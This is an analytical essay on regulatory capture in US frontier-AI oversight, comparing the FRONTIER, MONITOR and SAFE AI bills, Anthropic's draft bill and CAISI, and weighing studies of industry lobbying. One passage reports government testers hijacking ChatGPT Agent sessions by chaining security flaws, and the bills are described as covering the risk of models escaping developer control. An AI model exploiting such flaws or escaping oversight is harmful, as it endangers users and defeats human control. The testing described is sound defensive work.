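The board's nine months of advice on a voluntary framework provide little evidence about capture. The board couldn't bind anybody, and the framework largely covered steps that several developers had already promised to take, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. The board's end is more informative, because a new administration could remove it at once when its only basis was an executive order. The EU's advisory bodies have a basis in legislation and would be harder to abolish.

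CAISI, the testing office in the Commerce Department, has no board seats for company executives. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after their release. Those agreements were voluntary and gave it no power to stop a release.

The arrangement has produced at least one clear success. In 2025, according to OpenAI, CAISI's staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites on a person's behalf. By combining the flaws with another attack, they could take over an agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI had a good reason to publicise a problem it had solved quickly. But the case still shows that government testers with no vote, and no developer on their board, can find something a developer missed, although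 they needed the developer's cooperation to get access.

The government has since become more forceful. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also suggest that the administration already runs something close to an approval system for new models, though without a statute. Such a system makes it hard for developers to know what it requires and for the public to know whether it treats every company the same.

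### What the bills would ask of developers

Many advocacy groups want Congress to keep AI companies from writing the rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding standards set by government and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

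Three proposals would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Licensed verifiers hired by developers (July version) | Evaluations under a new regulator | Government evaluators inside companies |
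| Power over releases | Government can block a model that poses an imminent and very large risk | Government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before release | Government can block dangerous models and limit the growth of capabilities |
| State laws | Overrides some | Stronger laws survive (revised version) | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |

The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to private organisations. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, presents the July version as a national, risk-based framework. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verifiers, welcomed the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But verifiers whom developers choose could be as lenient as the auditors' peer reviewers.

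ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticised the July bill for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had sponsored the bill with the Republican Obernolte, released a revised version in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. It also extended the bill to catastrophic risks from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator could end up checking companies largely against plans they wrote themselves.

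Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, so the developer would have to show that the model is safe enough. The regulator would still need its own experts to judge the evidence, because a developer that prepares the whole application can choose which results to emphasise.

The SAFE AI Act addresses this problem most directly. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see how a developer trains a model and ask questions before anybody prepares a report. The developer would also be liable for unintended actions its models take against third parties. Three House members, one of them a Republican, wrote the draft. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

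Embedded evaluators could reduce the government's dependence on what companies choose to submit, but they would work every day alongside the people they were checking. In 2009 an internal review led by David Beim of Columbia Business School found that New York Federal Reserve supervisors, some of whom were stationed at the banks they oversaw, were often too deferential to those banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed resident inspectors at power plants, limits how long they can stay at one site. An AI regulator should therefore rotate its evaluators, have a separate team review their findings, and impose a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a developer.

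Amodei's preferred model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the agency certifies it, and the agency can ground the aircraft later if it finds a defect. The comparison is attractive because aviation became very safe under a regulator with these powers. It also fits Amodei's argument that an AI agency should be able to block releases from its first day.

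However, the FAA also shows how a public regulator can lose control of its own decisions. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing made a flight-control system more powerful during development, and important FAA staff didn't understand the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing could influence the agency without a vote in its leadership because the agency relied on Boeing for information and staff. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

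Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, is also much weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An aircraft maker has to show that its product is safe, but under this draft the government would have to show that a model was an imminent danger before blocking it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

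Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition would rule out an obvious bribe, but evaluators might still favor a developer in the hope of being hired again. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The deadline is useful, but the 72 hours would start when the assessment ended, even if the evaluator had found the danger earlier.

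In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic says the draft reflects policies it has promoted openly since June. Both can be true, because a company may sincerely want a regulator and still draft a law that limits the regulator's power over its own products. This is a good reason for Congress to accept technical advice from developers without letting any of them write the threshold for intervention.

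OpenAI would build on CAISI. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed reworking the office into a single point of contact for developers, who would cooperate voluntarily and get relief from state laws in return. It has since argued for a stronger CAISI. The office already has testers and working relationships with companies, so expanding it would be quicker than starting again. A draft bill from June would give it a basis in law and a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But legal status alone wouldn't give CAISI the power to block a model or guarantee it access to models, so a developer could still decide how much the office learned.

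### Influence without a seat

Research on AI lobbying suggests that keeping developers off the board would not be enough to prevent capture, because most of their influence does not come from votes. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from academia, government and civil society about how industry influences it, and sorted the answers into 15 possible methods. Of the 17 experts, 15 mentioned setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence through academics, and nine control of information.

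Without a seat on the oversight body, a company can still persuade officials to concentrate on one risk and neglect another, pay for the research they read, or release only its most reassuring test results. Wei and colleagues also cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of them.

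These interviews are useful history but limited evidence. Seventeen people can't represent everyone who works on AI policy, and the researchers didn't interview anyone from industry to get the companies' side. An expert's mention of lobbying doesn't show that it changed a law. The interviews also predate the Trump administration, the Joint Commitment and the current bills. Wei and colleagues also say that industry participation can be desirable.

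Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles for signs of capture and found 249 instances of 27 methods of capture, in 89 of the articles. Two researchers labeled each article separately and then agreed on final labels. Before they conferred, their labels matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped in part for 44, and had nothing in common for 35. Discussion can correct mistakes, but that much disagreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

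Researchers drew 25 of the articles from a collection about capture that colleagues had compiled. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The combined total therefore depends on the mix of articles and can't show how common lobbying is. Private lobbying may also never reach the news.

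The 249 instances include breaking copyright law, exaggerating what AI can do and complaining about unfair rules, so they can't be counted as 249 captured decisions. Some of these can help a company influence a regulator, but a company can also break copyright law without influencing anyone. Birhane and colleagues say their results can't establish an effect on regulation. The study does catalogue a wide range of methods that a rule about board seats would not affect.

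The study also can't show whether formal seats make capture worse, because its category for direct involvement in rule-making counts only involvement without a clear legal mandate. A developer given a board seat by statute would fall outside that category, even if it used the seat to weaken every rule. The interviews can't show whether seats make capture worse either.

People who favour seats can reasonably reply that if developers will influence the regulator anyway, a formal seat at least makes some of that influence visible. Researchers could compare the votes of FDA advisers with and without industry ties because the FDA published both the votes and the ties. Nobody could do the same for the code of practice workshops, because developers had no votes and outsiders could see only the resulting drafts.

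But a developer with a seat and a vote on the board could still lobby the White House. The visibility also comes from publishing records, which a regulator can do without giving anyone a vote. It could publish developers' written submissions with trade secrets removed, log its meetings with them, and say which of their suggestions it accepted. It could require the same disclosures from civil society groups, which may have wealthy donors with interests of their own.

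If a company persuades a regulator never to consider a risk, there may be no vote or draft to publish. Records would still not show this method of influence, which the experts in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned most often. Independent advisers therefore need the power to raise a subject themselves. The EU's scientific panel can prepare a warning about a model on its own initiative, and in October it held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The Advisory Forum, where civil society has its seats, generally gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them.
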